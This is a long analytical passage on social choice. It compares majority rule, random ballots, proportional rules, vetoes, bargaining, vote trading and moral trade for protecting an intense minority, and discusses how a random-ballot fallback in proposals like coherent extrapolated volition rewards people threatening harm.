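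If the ninety are exactly indifferent, they pass the decision on until it reaches one of the ten, so B always wins. If they tossed a coin instead of passing, B would win 55% of the time. But if each of the ninety prefers A with a strength of even 0.001, B's chance drops from 100% to 10%, and expected total welfare drops from 200 to about 20. Under majority rule, B's chance drops from 100% to zero, leaving the ten with nothing.

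Passing works well with two options, but with more it can produce a lottery that every voter likes less than some other lottery. Brandl and colleagues give an example with four voters and four options in which everyone would rather toss a coin between two of the options. They prove that, with at least four voters and four options, any extension of the random ballot that treats voters and options equally will sometimes either produce such a lottery or let a voter gain by lying about their preferences.

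### Chance and fanatics

Many people would object to leaving a serious decision to chance. In *Efficient democratic decisions via nondeterministic proportional consensus*, Heitzig and Simmons (2020) accept that few would toss a coin to decide which of two newlyweds should be the household's dictator. They think coin tosses would suit the couple's many everyday decisions better, because less is at stake each time and the luck evens out.

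The results of the draws even out slowly for a small minority. Over ten independent draws, the ten have a 35% chance of winning nothing and a 26% chance of winning at least twice. Over 1,000 draws, they would usually win between 80 and 120 times, but few groups face 1,000 serious decisions.

In *Lottery Voting*, Amar (1995) describes a system in which each district draws one ballot to choose its representative. Individual districts may get odd results, but the legislature as a whole should be fairly representative. A party with 10% support in each of 100 districts would usually win between 5 and 15 seats. Amar (1984) thinks lottery voting is suitable for choosing representatives but not for deciding issues.

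However, holding a tenth of the seats doesn't give a group a tenth of the power. Heitzig and Simmons point out that even a faction with 49% of the seats may be unable to influence any decision if the legislature uses majority rule. Ten representatives would lose by 90 to 10, just as the ten voters do.

A more serious problem is that the draw sometimes picks a fanatic, and averaging over many decisions does not make up for a catastrophe in one of them. If one voter in 100 wants something terrible, the chance of picking such a voter is only 1% per draw, but over 69 draws it is more likely than not to happen at least once.

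Terrible options could be kept off the ballot, and Heitzig and Simmons assume that every option already respects the law and basic rights. But someone has to decide which options qualify, and the lottery doesn't divide that power. Alternatively, the controller could draw again whenever the drawn ballot names an option with less than 5% support. This would stop a lone fanatic but not a fanatical tenth of the population, and raising the threshold above 10% would also shut out the ten.

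Heitzig and Simmons also compared voting methods in over 2.5 million simulated decisions. On a scale where 0% is a voter's least-preferred option and 100% is their favourite, average satisfaction was 57% under the random ballot, 61% under lotteries that encourage compromise, and about 67% under plurality voting and three other majoritarian methods. These figures depend on how the simulation generated people's preferences, but they suggest that giving groups a chance of deciding in proportion to their size lowers average satisfaction.

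### Taking turns

A group that makes a series of decisions can divide them among its members without relying on luck. In *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making*, Chandak, Goel and Peters (2023) study a model in which voters say in each round which options they approve of, and a decision-maker picks one option. A voter's welfare is the number of rounds in which they approve of the decision.

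Their basic guarantee is that if a fraction α of voters agree on an option in a fraction β of the rounds, at least a fraction αβ of all the decisions should satisfy the group, rounded down to a whole number. If a tenth of the voters agree in all ten rounds, they must get at least one decision. With only nine rounds, they are guaranteed none. If they agree in only half the rounds, it takes 20 rounds to guarantee them one.

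A decision "satisfies" the group in this sense if at least one member approves of it, so each member may approve of only a few decisions. A stronger guarantee requires some single member to approve of the full number of decisions.

One rule that meets the basic guarantee comes from Lars Edvard Phragmén, who devised it in 1894 for electing members of the Swedish parliament. Each decision creates a load of 1, which the rule divides among voters who approve of it. In each round, the rule picks the option that minimizes the highest total load on any supporter who shares that option's load. People who have already had many decisions go their way therefore have less influence on the next one.

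Suppose the running example repeats for ten rounds, with the ten approving only of B and the ninety only of A. Each win for A adds 1/90 to the load of each of the ninety, while a win for B adds 1/10 to the load of each of the ten. A wins the first eight rounds. In round nine, another win for A would bring the load of each of the ninety to 9/90, or 1/10, so the options tie. Whichever wins that round, the other wins the last, so B gets exactly one of the ten decisions.

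Now suppose that the ninety approve of both options. Choosing B would add 1/100 to the load of each of the 100 people, while choosing A would add 1/90 to the load of each of the ninety. B wins the first round, and since everyone's load rises equally, it also wins the other nine rounds.

| Method, over ten rounds | Wins for B | Total gain for the ten | Total gain for the ninety | Overall total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
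| Majority rule | 0 | 0 | 900 | 900 |
| Random ballot (average) | 1 | 200 | 810 | 1,010 |
| Phragmén, ninety approve only of A | 1 | 200 | 810 | 1,010 |
| Phragmén, ninety approve of both | 10 | 2,000 | 0 | 2,000 |
| Weighting by strength | 10 | 2,000 | 0 | 2,000 |

A majority that is exactly indifferent loses nothing by approving of both options, but one that weakly prefers A gives up all ten rounds by doing so, when it could have won nine. The rule takes account of the minority's refusal to approve of A, but not the reason for it. Ten people who barely preferred B would also win all ten rounds if they never approved of A and the majority approved of both.

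The rule also ignores which decisions matter most. If the ten have a strength of 20 in the first round and 1 in all the others, their turn still comes in round nine or ten, when it is worth a total of 10 to them instead of 200.

Proportional Approval Voting, another rule that Chandak and colleagues study, chooses the decisions for all the rounds together. A voter's first approved decision counts as 1, the second as 1/2, the third as 1/3 and so on, and the rule maximises the sum over all voters. If the ninety approve only of A, giving B one round adds 10 × 1 = 10 to the sum and subtracts the value of the ninety's tenth win, 90 × 1/10 = 9. Giving B a second round would add only 10 × 1/2 = 5 and subtract 90 × 1/9 = 10, so B gets one round. This rule also meets the stronger guarantee, but the controller must know everyone's preferences for every round in advance.

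Chandak and colleagues tested their rules on answers to moral dilemmas about self-driving cars. They trained a model of each country's moral preferences and used the models as voters. Their summary on AIhub, *Proportional aggregation of preferences for sequential decision making* (2024), reports that a single model trained on everyone's answers behaved much like a majority vote. It produced less equal results than the proportional rules and only slightly higher average welfare. In *Proportional Representation for Artificial Intelligence*, Peters suggests using similar rules when training AI models on human judgments.

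A controller may also need a single ranking of its options rather than a series of separate decisions. *The End Justifies the Mean* (2026) discusses a rule by Lederer under which any fraction of voters agree with roughly that fraction of the ranking's pairwise comparisons. This guarantees little to the ten, since a random ranking would agree with about half of anyone's comparisons. The guarantee matters mainly when their views are almost the reverse of the majority's.

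### Splitting a budget

Money is easier to divide than a yes/no decision. Suppose A and B are two uses of a budget, and a tenth of the money brings a tenth of the benefit. Spending a tenth on B and the rest on A gives each of the ten 2 and each of the ninety 0.9, for a total of 101. This equals the expected total under the random ballot, but the result doesn't depend on chance. If B is a bridge, though, a tenth of the money may buy nothing useful, and the total falls to 81, which is less than under majority rule.

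The Method of Equal Shares handles projects that the controller must fund in full or not at all. Chandak and colleagues note that it is already used in participatory budgeting, where residents vote on how to spend public money. Each resident controls an equal part of the budget, and a project's supporters must cover its cost. Among the projects whose supporters can pay, the method repeatedly picks the one that keeps the largest individual contribution as small as possible.

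If 100 residents have $1 million to spend, each controls $10,000, so the ten control $100,000. Nobody can outvote them on how to use it, but they can't fund anything that costs more unless others join in.

The version based on approval ignores strength of preference, which can hurt the ten even when they spend only their own share. Suppose they approve of a $100,000 playground that each values at 20 and a $50,000 set of benches that each values at 1, and nobody else supports either. The benches cost each supporter only $5,000, so the method funds them first, and the ten can no longer afford the playground. They would do better not to approve of the benches.

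Chandak and colleagues adapt the method to a series of decisions by giving each voter a budget of 1 and charging the same price for every decision. With 100 voters and ten rounds, each decision costs 10. The ninety voters who want A can pay for it with 1/9 each, so A wins the first nine rounds, which uses up their budgets. The ten who want B then spend their whole budgets to win the last round.

The ten may therefore lose their share of the decisions if they no longer agree by the time their turn comes. Chandak and colleagues give an example in which 70 people outvote 30 for seven rounds, and then each of the 30 wants something different in the last three. Together the 30 still have 30 units, enough for three decisions, but none of them has enough for one alone. The method then stops, and most ways of deciding the remaining rounds give those to the 70 as well.

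### A share of the vetoes

Groups can also divide the power to reject options. The economist Hervé Moulin proposed this in 1981, and Ianovski and Kondratev (2020), in *Computing the proportional veto core*, explain how it works. If there are *m* options and a group makes up a fraction *t* of the voters, the group can veto

⌈*mt*⌉ − 1

options, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. A group blocks an option if its members all prefer enough other options to it that they could veto everything else. The proportional veto core is the set of options that no group can block, and Moulin proved that it always contains at least one.

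With two options, the ten can veto ⌈0.2⌉ − 1 = 0 options and the ninety can veto ⌈1.8⌉ − 1 = 1. The ninety veto B, and A wins, as it would under majority rule. A tenth of the voters can't veto anything unless there are at least 11 options.

Suppose the options are the whole numbers from 0 to 10. The ninety want the lowest number and the ten want the highest. The ten can veto option 0 and the ninety can veto options 2 to 10, so option 1 wins. The ten have moved the result a tenth of the way towards their side, and they would have moved it just as far even if they had hardly cared.

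Ianovski and Kondratev give an example of when this kind of protection makes sense. Sixty people rank three options *a*, *b*, *c*, and forty rank them *b*, *c*, *a*. Majority rule picks *a*, but the forty can veto *a* and the sixty can veto *c*, which leaves *b*. If the options are meeting times, *b* lets most people attend. If they are settlements to an armed conflict, *a* is unlikely to stop the violence. But if they are candidates for president, *b* would face constant challenges because 60% of the public opposed them, so *a* may be better.

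The core can contain more than one option. Ianovski and Kondratev show that it contains half the options on average when people's rankings are random and there are many voters and few options.

Whoever writes the list of options can also influence the result. If the list contains A and ten slightly different versions of B, the ten people can veto A, while the ninety can veto only nine versions of B. The remaining version of B wins, even though the ninety prefer A to every version of B.

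### Common ground and the Habermas Machine

*Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) proposes using the veto core in the Habermas Machine, an AI system that Tessler and colleagues introduced in 2024 to draft statements of a group's shared views. A language model writes 16 statements based on the members' opinions, another model predicts how each member would rank them, and a voting method called the Schulze rule picks one. The system repeats this process to get four candidates. The members then rank those themselves, and the Schulze rule picks the winner.

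Chooi and colleagues object that the Schulze rule is majoritarian and can override a minority to satisfy a slim majority. Tessler and colleagues found that minority opinions did influence the winning statements on average across their experiments, but this does not guarantee the same result for every group.

A language model can write an unlimited number of statements, so Chooi and colleagues replace the number of options with the probability that the model writes them. A tenth of the group can block a statement if they all prefer a set of other statements that the model would write more than 90% of the time. If 99% of the model's statements are neutral and 1% insult this minority, the minority can block the insults. Under the Schulze rule, an insulting statement would win if a slight majority preferred it to the neutral ones.

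But if 20% of the statements insulted the ten equally badly, they would prefer only the other 80% to any given insult, which isn't enough to block it. The protection therefore depends on what the model usually produces, and Chooi and colleagues acknowledge that voters must find the distribution of statements broadly acceptable.

They tested several rules on six political topics, with a language model writing the statements and playing the voters. They measured how far each winning statement was from the veto core, with 0 as the best score. On abortion, a veto-based rule averaged 0.0008, the Schulze rule 0.0108 and a random choice 0.0609. Plurality voting did worse than chance, at 0.0865. The Schulze rule's winners were close to the core in these simulations, even though the rule doesn't guarantee it.

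Chooi and colleagues also show how the controller could account for strength of preference, by giving each option a probability proportional to its total value to the voters. This would make valuable options harder to veto. But they first rescale each voter's values to add up to 1, which can cancel out differences in strength when there are only two options. If A's supporters place no value on B and B's supporters place none on A, the weights are 90% for A and 10% for B, and A wins.

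Without the rescaling, B's weight in the running example would be 200/290, or 69%. The ten can veto A only if B's weight exceeds 90%, which would require a strength above 81. That threshold is the square of the 9 they must exceed when the controller adds up strengths.

### Is it right to ignore strength?

A controller might divide control by numbers because it can't measure how strongly people feel. Suppose it knows that each of the ninety has a strength of 1 but can't tell whether each of the ten has a strength of 20 or 1. Always choosing A could lose 110 in total welfare, and always choosing B could lose 80. The random ballot would have an expected loss of 99 if the ten are intense. Choosing B about 58% of the time would limit the expected loss to about 46 in either case. Uncertainty about strength is therefore a reason to hedge, but not a reason to give the ten exactly a tenth of the control.

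The better argument for Saunders's lottery is that it gives everyone the same chance to decide, without anyone having to prove that they care enough to deserve it. Amar adds that lottery voting reduces the need for judges to decide which minorities warrant special protection. Lottery voting partly avoids Dahl's problem of identifying which minorities are intense, but it does so by giving the same share of control to those that aren't.

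A minority can also trade its guaranteed share. If the ten care far more about one decision than about the others, they could offer to give up their share of the others in exchange for control of that one.

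## Bargains and threats when each group holds a share

How much the ten can get for their share depends on what the ninety want from them and on what everyone would have if they couldn't agree. In 1950, the mathematician John Nash proposed a standard rule for fair bargains. Under this rule, the fair agreement is the one with the largest Nash product, which is the product of each person's gain over what they would get without an agreement.

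### One issue, then several

Suppose first that A and B are the only things to bargain over. The group can divide control of the decision or hold a lottery, so that B gets a share *x* and A gets the rest. If the talks fail, everyone gets nothing. Each member of the minority gains *Sx* from an agreement, and each member of the majority gains *s*(1 − *x*).

A product is largest where its logarithm is largest. If a fraction *m* of the people are in the minority, the average logarithm of everyone's gains is

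*m* log(*Sx*) + (1 − *m*) log(*s*(1 − *x*)).

The strengths *S* and *s* only add constants to this, so they don't affect which *x* is best. Setting the slope to zero gives *m*/*x* = (1 − *m*)/(1 − *x*), so *x* = *m*. The ten get a tenth, as they would under a random ballot, whether their strength is 20 or 20,000.

Now suppose that the majority also cares about other issues. These are worth a total of *k* to each of its members, in units where winning this issue is worth 1. The minority doesn't care about them at all, so it gives up any say in them. Each majority member now gains 1 − *x* + *k*, and the best *x* satisfies

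*m*/*x* = (1 − *m*)/(1 + *k* − *x*), or in other words *x* = *m*(1 + *k*).

Since *x* can't be more than 1, the minority gets *m*(1 + *k*) or 1, whichever is smaller. The ten get a fifth of the issue if *k* is 1, half of it if *k* is 4, and all of it once *k* reaches 9.

Nine also matters when a controller adds up strengths, because a tenth of the group then wins only if its members feel more than nine times as strongly as the rest. But here the 9 is a ratio between the majority's own priorities, so nobody has to judge whether one person feels more strongly than another. The minority's own strength still makes no difference. Ten people who barely cared about B would also win the whole issue, as long as they cared about nothing else. This kind of bargain rewards narrow interests rather than intense ones, though the two often go together.

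The result assumes that the two groups have different priorities. If they disagreed about every issue and ranked the issues the same way, the ten would have nothing to concede that mattered less to them than to the ninety, and they would get a tenth of everything. The result also assumes that the ninety are honest about what they want. If *k* is really 9 but they convince everyone that it is 1, the ten get only a fifth.

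The result also depends on the product having one factor per person. If the groups bargained as two parties with one factor each, the minority would get half of a single issue however few members it had, because *x*(1 − *x*) is largest at a half. The assumption that most favors the minority is that the ninety get nothing on any issue unless the ten agree. In practice, ninety people rarely need the consent of ten for something like road repairs.

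### If the talks fail

Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, assumes that without a deal, the two sides fight and one wins outright. In his example, deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems, and animal welfarists want to reduce wild animals' suffering even if that means removing their habitats. If total victory is worth 100 to each side, the ecologists' 80% chance of winning is worth 80 to them, and the welfarists' 20% chance is worth 20 to them.

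Both sides can do better by compromising than by fighting, because the first concessions take little from the side that makes them. The welfarists can start with the insects that the ecologists care about least. Tomasik supposes that if the welfarists get *a*, the ecologists get 100 − *a*²/100. The product of the two sides' gains over fighting is then largest when the welfarists get about 33 and the ecologists about 89.

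In bargains backed by threats, a group's size matters only if it helps the group win a fight. Tomasik accepts that compromise is "necessarily weighted by power", even though this fits poorly with our ideas about democracy. A group with 10% of the population but a 1% chance of winning should therefore expect a share closer to 1% than to 10%.

Under a random ballot, the ten have a tenth of the power by design. But what they can sell still depends on what one of them would do if drawn. Suppose that the draw covers all the issues at once, and that a B supporter who won it would also cancel everything else the majority wants. Without a deal, each majority member can expect (1 − *m*)(1 + *k*). A deal improves on this by *m*(1 + *k*) − *x*, and it raises the minority's share from *m* to *x*. The best *x* now satisfies

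*m*/(*x* − *m*) = (1 − *m*)/(*m*(1 + *k*) − *x*), or in other words *x* = *m*(1 + *mk*).

The ten then need a *k* of 90 to win the whole issue. If a B supporter would leave the other issues to the majority anyway, the ten have nothing to trade, and their share stays at a tenth whatever *k* is.

| Value of the other issues to each of the ninety (*k*) | The ten's share if no deal means nothing for anyone | Under a random ballot, if the ten would cancel the other issues | Under a random ballot, if the ten would leave them alone |
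|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 20% | 11% | 10% |
| 9 | 100% | 19% | 10% |
| 40 | 100% | 50% | 10% |
| 90 | 100% | 100% | 10% |

The result in the last two columns is uncomfortable, because the ten get a better deal if everyone believes they would cancel the other issues, even though they gain nothing from doing so. Tomasik gives a more innocent example of the same kind of leverage. One faction has two thirds of the power and wants to fill the world with paperclips, and another has one third and wants staples. If paperclips can fit inside staples, the staple faction can demand more than a third in return for putting them there. It can do this only because it wouldn't have bothered to put them there otherwise.

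A random-ballot fallback also gives large majorities a reason to negotiate. *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, the forum post in which 51% of people mildly want to hurt the other 49%, contrasts this with majority rule. Suppose that persecuting the minority is worth 1 to each member of the majority, and getting their way on everything else is worth 100. Under majority rule they are certain of both, so they have no reason to negotiate. Under a random ballot they have a 49% chance of losing everything else to someone who takes no account of their wishes. They can avoid that risk by agreeing to give up the persecution, which is worth only 1 to them.

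*A problem shared by many different alignment targets* concludes that the majority would back down instantly. The majority probably would stop the persecution, but it isn't obvious that it would do so without getting something in return. If persecution would harm each of the 49 by a thousand units, a 51% chance of it is an expected loss of 510 for each of them, and they would give up nearly everything else to avoid it. The majority's willingness to persecute them therefore gives it bargaining power.

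### Trading votes

Under majority rule, a small group can bargain with its votes. *Revealing the Anatomy of Vote Trading* (2016) describes the usual form, logrolling, in which two legislators vote for each other's preferred bills. Both gain if each cares most about their own bill. Logrolling is hard to measure because legislators have good reason to keep it quiet, since their supporters may dislike seeing them vote with the other side.

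Suppose the ninety are split 46 to 44 on a second issue, which is worth 3 to each of them and nothing to the ten. The ten offer to vote with the 44 on that issue, and the 44 vote for B in return. B and the 44's position on the second issue both win by 54 to 46. Each of the 44 loses 1 on B and gains 3 on the second issue. The 46 could have prevented this only by offering to vote for B themselves, so the ten get B either way.

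In the running example, this deal raises total welfare by 104, but the 46 lose 4 each without having agreed to anything. The same deal would go through if the ten had a strength of only 2, and total welfare would then fall by 76. A vote trade depends on what each trader cares about most, and neither trader has any reason to consider the losses of people outside the trade.

When many pairs trade votes, the losses they impose on others can leave every trader worse off. Suppose a legislature has three members, and each pair of members has two projects, one benefiting each of them. Each project is worth 5 to the member it benefits and costs the other two members 3 each. Without trading, every project would fail by 2 to 1. If one pair trades votes, both of its projects pass, each trader gains 5 − 3 = 2, and the third member loses 6. If all three pairs trade, each member gains 2 twice and loses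 6 once, for a net loss of 2. A member who refuses to trade while the other two go ahead does even worse, losing 6. Lazrak and Zhang (2023), in *Democratic Policy Decisions with Decentralized Promises Contingent on Vote Outcome*, trace the worry about costs to outsiders back to Anthony Downs in 1957, and credit William Riker and Steven Brams with the 1973 argument that these costs could make vote trading undesirable.

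Lazrak and Zhang are more optimistic about a different kind of deal. In their model, any committee member, including those who want to keep the status quo, can make binding promises of money or favours that fall due only if a reform passes, or only if it fails. They prove that when no coalition could profitably overturn these promises, the side with the larger total strength always wins.

The ten need 41 more votes to pass B. Paying 41 people 1 each would cover their losses, but the deal wouldn't last, because the other 49 would still lose 1 each if B passed. Each of them could promise 0.5 to a single member of the 41 for switching back, which would create a 50–50 tie and defeat B. By Lazrak and Zhang's conditions, the cheapest stable deal compensates all ninety for their loss. It costs 90 in total, or 9 for each of the ten, who each still come out 11 ahead. The ten can afford this only if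 their total strength is more than 90, so the bargain gives the same winner as adding up strengths.

This relies on the 49 being able to organise. Each of them would rather let the other 48 pay for the counter-offer. *Moral public goods are a big deal*, from Forethought, a research group that studies how advanced AI could shape the long-term future, argues that this problem is surprisingly hard to escape even with much better technology. If the 49 fail to organise, the ten need to pay only 41 people. Any strength above 4.1 is then enough for B to pass, even with a total well below A's.

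The model also assumes that everyone knows how strongly everyone else feels, and that when someone keeps a promise, the giver loses exactly as much as the recipient gains. The second assumption is roughly right for small sums between people of similar means, but badly wrong if the ten are rich, since they can then buy the vote with money they will hardly miss.

Similar promises occur in real legislatures. Lazrak and Zhang point to the amendments that helped the Affordable Care Act pass the US Congress in 2010. They also mention a less admirable case from the British railway boom of the 1840s. Rules restricted MPs from voting on companies in which they had a personal interest, and evidence suggests that they traded votes with each other instead.

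In *Does Vote Trading Improve Welfare?*, Casella and Macé (2020) review the theory and experiments and conclude that vote trading and markets for votes are typically inefficient. They are more optimistic about systems like storable votes, which avoid side deals because people trade only with themselves, though storable votes did little for a group as small as the ten.

### Trading for moral reasons

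People can also trade because they disagree about what is right. The philosopher Toby Ord calls this moral trade. Suppose Annie cares a lot about recycling and Bob cares a lot about preventing littering. If Bob agrees to recycle and Annie agrees to stop littering, both think the world is better.

Tomasik quotes a proposal that Ord made in 2008 for charities on opposite sides of debates such as gun control. They could each give the same amount to a cause they both support instead of spending that money to cancel each other out. If the ten donate $20 each to campaign for B and the ninety donate $1 each to campaign for A, B's campaign has $200 and A's has $90. Each campaign can divert $90 to a cause such as malaria nets, and B's keeps its $110 advantage.

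Tomasik hadn't heard of any organisation doing this, and he offers some plausible reasons. Each side may think its own dollars work better than its opponent's, or may not want to admit that they work worse. Some advocacy groups also provide services that the other side doesn't cancel out. And some donors may be more interested in showing which side they are on than in changing policy.

Strong moral feelings can make bargains harder to reach. Tomasik cites research on "sacred values", which people refuse to trade for money and may defend harder if someone offers it. This is a problem for an intense minority that treats its issue as sacred, or that wants to buy out a majority that does. People are more willing to trade one sacred value for another.

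In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill ask how far moral trade could go. They think most people are unlikely to converge on the right moral view and act on it, so they consider whether a minority that does could get most of what it wants by bargaining. They compare this minority to a collector who intensely wants to own every Roman coin bearing Julius Caesar's portrait. He could buy most of them with a tiny fraction of the world's wealth, because their owners would rather have his money.

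In one of their cases, most people would be happy with a pleasant, recognisable society, while a smaller group of utilitarians wants as much wellbeing as possible. The majority could take the Milky Way and leave every other reachable galaxy to the utilitarians. Both groups would then get a future close to the best possible by their own standards, even if one group was much smaller. The same mechanism, on a far smaller scale, gives the ten all of B when *k* is 9.

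The trade works because the majority is satisfied with one galaxy. If both groups always want more, trade can at most give each the full value of all the resources instead of only its own share. The *Moral public goods* article notes that this only doubles the value for two parties with half each. By the same arithmetic, a group with a tenth of the resources could get up to ten times as much value, while the group with the other nine tenths could get only about 11% more. Reaching even these limits would require a use of resources that was ideal for both groups.

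Similar views can make trade harder. Two people who both value worship but believe in different gods can't easily satisfy each other, while either could probably strike a deal with an environmentalist. Timing also matters. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that people can satisfy their most urgent needs cheaply now, but once they are very rich, their remaining wants may be much more expensive. In the formula, *k* is large while the majority still needs things that the minority doesn't care about and shrinks once the majority has them, so a minority with a niche cause should settle early.

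None of this helps if the minority never gets to bargain. Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that a majority could ban things that a minority values highly and the majority has little use for. But they are more worried about what happens when some people bargain with threats.

### Paying people not to do harm

In an ordinary trade, nobody ends up worse off than if the other party didn't exist, but a threat can leave its target worse off. In an example from Moorhouse and MacAskill, Bob cares a lot about animals and Alice doesn't, so she commits herself to mistreating many of them unless he gives her what she wants. Bob ends up worse off whether he gives in or refuses.

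They admit that they haven't studied threats in depth and that little has been published on them, partly because writing about threats may encourage them. But they think even a small number of threats that people carry out could wipe out much of the benefit of trade, especially if bad outcomes matter more than good ones or take fewer resources to produce. People with good values may also be less willing to make threats, so they could lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody carries out a threat.

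A rule against insincere threats would stop Alice, who has no real wish to hurt animals, but not someone who does. A forum argument about this concerns coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal for an extremely advanced AI. The AI would do what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and understood themselves better, to the extent that their wishes agreed.

Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, which sets out the proposal, says CEV need not be a majority vote, because a few people with a strong preference might outweigh many with a weak one. For example, if a small group strongly opposed hurting animals and nearly everyone else gained little from it, the small group should get its way. The page takes this idea from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "parliament", a method for someone who is unsure which moral theory is right. Each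 theory has delegates, who can use much of their limited influence on the decisions they care about most.

When the parliament is applied to people, every human gets a delegate. The delegates bargain as if a randomly drawn ballot would decide the vote, although it won't. Cederborg argues in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* (2023) that this arrangement gives the most power to whoever most wants to hurt others.

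His later post, *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, makes the argument with a man called Bill, who sincerely believes that everyone else deserves to suffer. If the other delegates ignore Bill's delegate, he will vote for universal suffering, and they must treat that outcome as having a small chance of winning. They can change his vote only by making concessions. The worse the outcome Bill wants, the more they will concede to avoid it.

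A reader of the 2023 post suggested a less lurid version in which five people, one of them a sadist, vote on cake or spanking. Suppose that cake is worth 1 to each of the other four and a spanking is worth −10. The random ballot is then worth 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 10 = −1.2 to each of them. They would do better to give the sadist all the cake, or even to accept a lighter spanking, worth −1, for certain.

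In Cederborg's version, a few fanatics want to punish heretics as severely as possible. They would give up a small chance of the maximum punishment in exchange for near certainty of a lesser one, and the heretics' delegates would agree. The lesser punishment can still be appalling if a clever AI can think of something much worse.

Bill's advantage comes from the fallback, so he would have it even if the controller measured everyone's feelings perfectly. Bob's single-minded preference, by contrast, wins because of how normalisation rescales it.

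Yudkowsky accepted the objection in a note added to the Arbital page in 2023. He supposes that 1% of people want to create Hell for everyone else and Hell is 100 times as bad as Heaven is good. The random ballot is then worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01 to the rest, which is slightly worse than nothing. The 1% could therefore demand the entire future in return for not creating Hell.

That is the most they could demand, but what they would get depends on how the bargaining works. Suppose they value owning the whole future as much as creating Hell. The Nash product with one factor per person gives them 2% of the future, and the version with one factor per side gives them 51%. Under the per-person rule, Hell would have to be 9,900 times as bad as Heaven is good before they got everything. A fair bargaining rule therefore weakens the threat considerably but doesn't cap its effect, and nobody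 knows how bad an outcome a superintelligent AI could create.

### Four possible repairs

One repair is to keep the random ballot as the fallback, but let delegates vote only for options that make at least one person better off and nobody worse off. Bill could then no longer vote for universal suffering. *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* objects that in a group of billions, anything the AI does, including nothing, will make somebody worse off, so no options are permitted. If one person sincerely thinks it terrible for heretics to go unpunished, then punishing them and sparing them each harm someone. If the AI uses doing nothing as the baseline, then doing nothing is harmless by definition, but every other option may still harm someone, and the delegates would again have nothing to vote for.

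Another fix is to drop the random ballot and let a majority decide if the talks fail. Bill is then powerless, but any 51% who agree can do whatever they like to the rest, which is the problem the random ballot was supposed to solve.

A fallback in which everyone gets nothing would handle Bill much better. If the 1% want only Hell, the Nash product with one factor per person gives them a chance of it equal to 0.01/(1 + *h*), where *h* is how bad Hell is compared with how good Heaven is. For an *h* of 100, that is about 0.01%. Wanting to do more harm lowers their chance of doing it. But this fallback gives everyone on Earth a veto, and anyone who would prefer that nothing happen has no reason to agree to a deal.

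Cederborg would rather change which preferences count. His 2023 post suggests that the AI should ignore a preference about another person unless it reflects concern for that person's wellbeing or that person approves of counting it. Bill's wish to make people suffer would then have no weight, so his delegate would have nothing to bargain with. Ronald Dworkin's rule against external preferences would also exclude Bill's wish, but it would exclude a parent's hopes for a child too, which Cederborg's rule still counts.

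Someone still has to decide what counts as concern. An inquisitor who tortures heretics to save their souls believes he is deeply concerned for their wellbeing. Cederborg thinks any common-sense reading would exclude such cases. That is probably true of the inquisitor but less clear for a strict parent or a public health campaign.

The rule also has a drawback, which the later post illustrates with a man called Dave, who likes to crack his knuckles. Everyone else wants him to become someone who doesn't, and they all feel equally strongly. The post concludes that no AI can both do what the group wants, which means changing Dave, and give him a real say over preferences about himself, which means leaving him alone. Most people would side with Dave, which suggests that they don't want a controller to follow the group's combined preferences on every subject, however it combines them.

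Dave's protection covers only preferences about Dave. It doesn't help the ten when deciding whether to build a bridge, because a preference about a bridge isn't about anyone in particular. It also may not help Bob with Alice, because she is threatening the animals he cares about and doesn't need to mention him.

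## When elected politicians side with an intense minority

Ten people in a hundred can rarely win a vote on B even if they all turn out, and they can't bargain with people who want nothing from them. But most people never vote on B. They vote for politicians who take positions on dozens of issues, and each voter has one vote to judge all those positions together.

Suppose a candidate must back A or B, and everyone in the running example also cares about taxes, schools and whether the candidate seems honest. A is worth only 1 to each of the ninety, so these other concerns usually decide their vote, and only 4 of them would change it over A. B is worth 20 to each of the ten, and 8 of them would change their vote over it. Backing B instead of A therefore gains 8 votes and loses 4, which is enough to turn a 52 to 48 loss into a 52 to 48 win.

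The 8 and 4 votes are roughly what we would expect if a person's chance of switching their vote is proportional to their strength of preference. At 4 percentage points per unit of strength, each of the ten has an 80% chance of switching and each of the ninety has a 4% chance, which gives 8 and 3.6 votes. A candidate who only wants votes would then side with the group whose strengths add up to more, even though each vote counts once.

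A rival candidate has no reason to side with the ninety, because backing A would win 4 votes and lose 8. So both candidates back B, and the ninety have no candidate who supports A.

As with turnout, the ten have only one vote each, so they lose if more than about 11% of the ninety would switch their votes over A. But it is much easier to stay below that figure here, because all ninety can vote without defeating the ten, as long as nearly all of them vote based on other issues.

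### Platforms that please several minorities

A platform can depart from what majorities want on many issues at once. *Condorcet Winners and Anscombe's Paradox Under Weighted Binary Voting* (Baharav, Constantinescu and Wattenhofer, 2025) starts with an example that requires no difference in intensity. Five people vote on three proposals. Two support all three, and the other three each support a different one and oppose the rest. Every proposal passes by 3 to 2. Yet three of the five people dislike most of the resulting platform and would vote to replace it with its exact opposite, which rejects all three proposals.

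If voters agree on how important each issue is, the damage is limited. Baharav and colleagues prove that there is always a platform that at least ties with its opposite and matches the majority on issues carrying more than half of the total importance. This guarantee fails if voters disagree about importance. Even with only two different sets of priorities among the voters, every platform with majority support can be arbitrarily far from the majority's view on the separate issues.

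A candidate can win by siding with several intense minorities against large majorities. Suppose that 100 people face three proposals. Seventeen people oppose the first so strongly that it decides their vote, another 17 feel that way about the second, and another 17 about the third. These voters mildly support the other two proposals, and the remaining 49 people mildly support all three. Each proposal has the support of 83 people, but a candidate who opposes all three beats one who supports all three by 51 to 49. With 17 proposals and a different three people passionately against each, every proposal would have 97% support, and the candidate who opposes them all would still win 51 to 49.

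Baharav and colleagues also give a condition that rules out this reversal. If the majority positions have at least three quarters of the total weight, counting each person's priorities, the platform made up of those positions can't lose to its opposite. In the three-issue example, those positions have 83% of the people but only about 49% of the weight.

The candidate who opposes everything can also lose. A rival could oppose only the third proposal and win by 49 to 34, because the 17 people who care about that proposal would have no reason to prefer either candidate. Someone who supports all three would then beat the rival by 49 to 17, but would lose to someone who opposes all three. A coalition of minorities can win an election, but a competitor can break it up by giving one of those minorities what it wants.

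### How do candidates know who cares?

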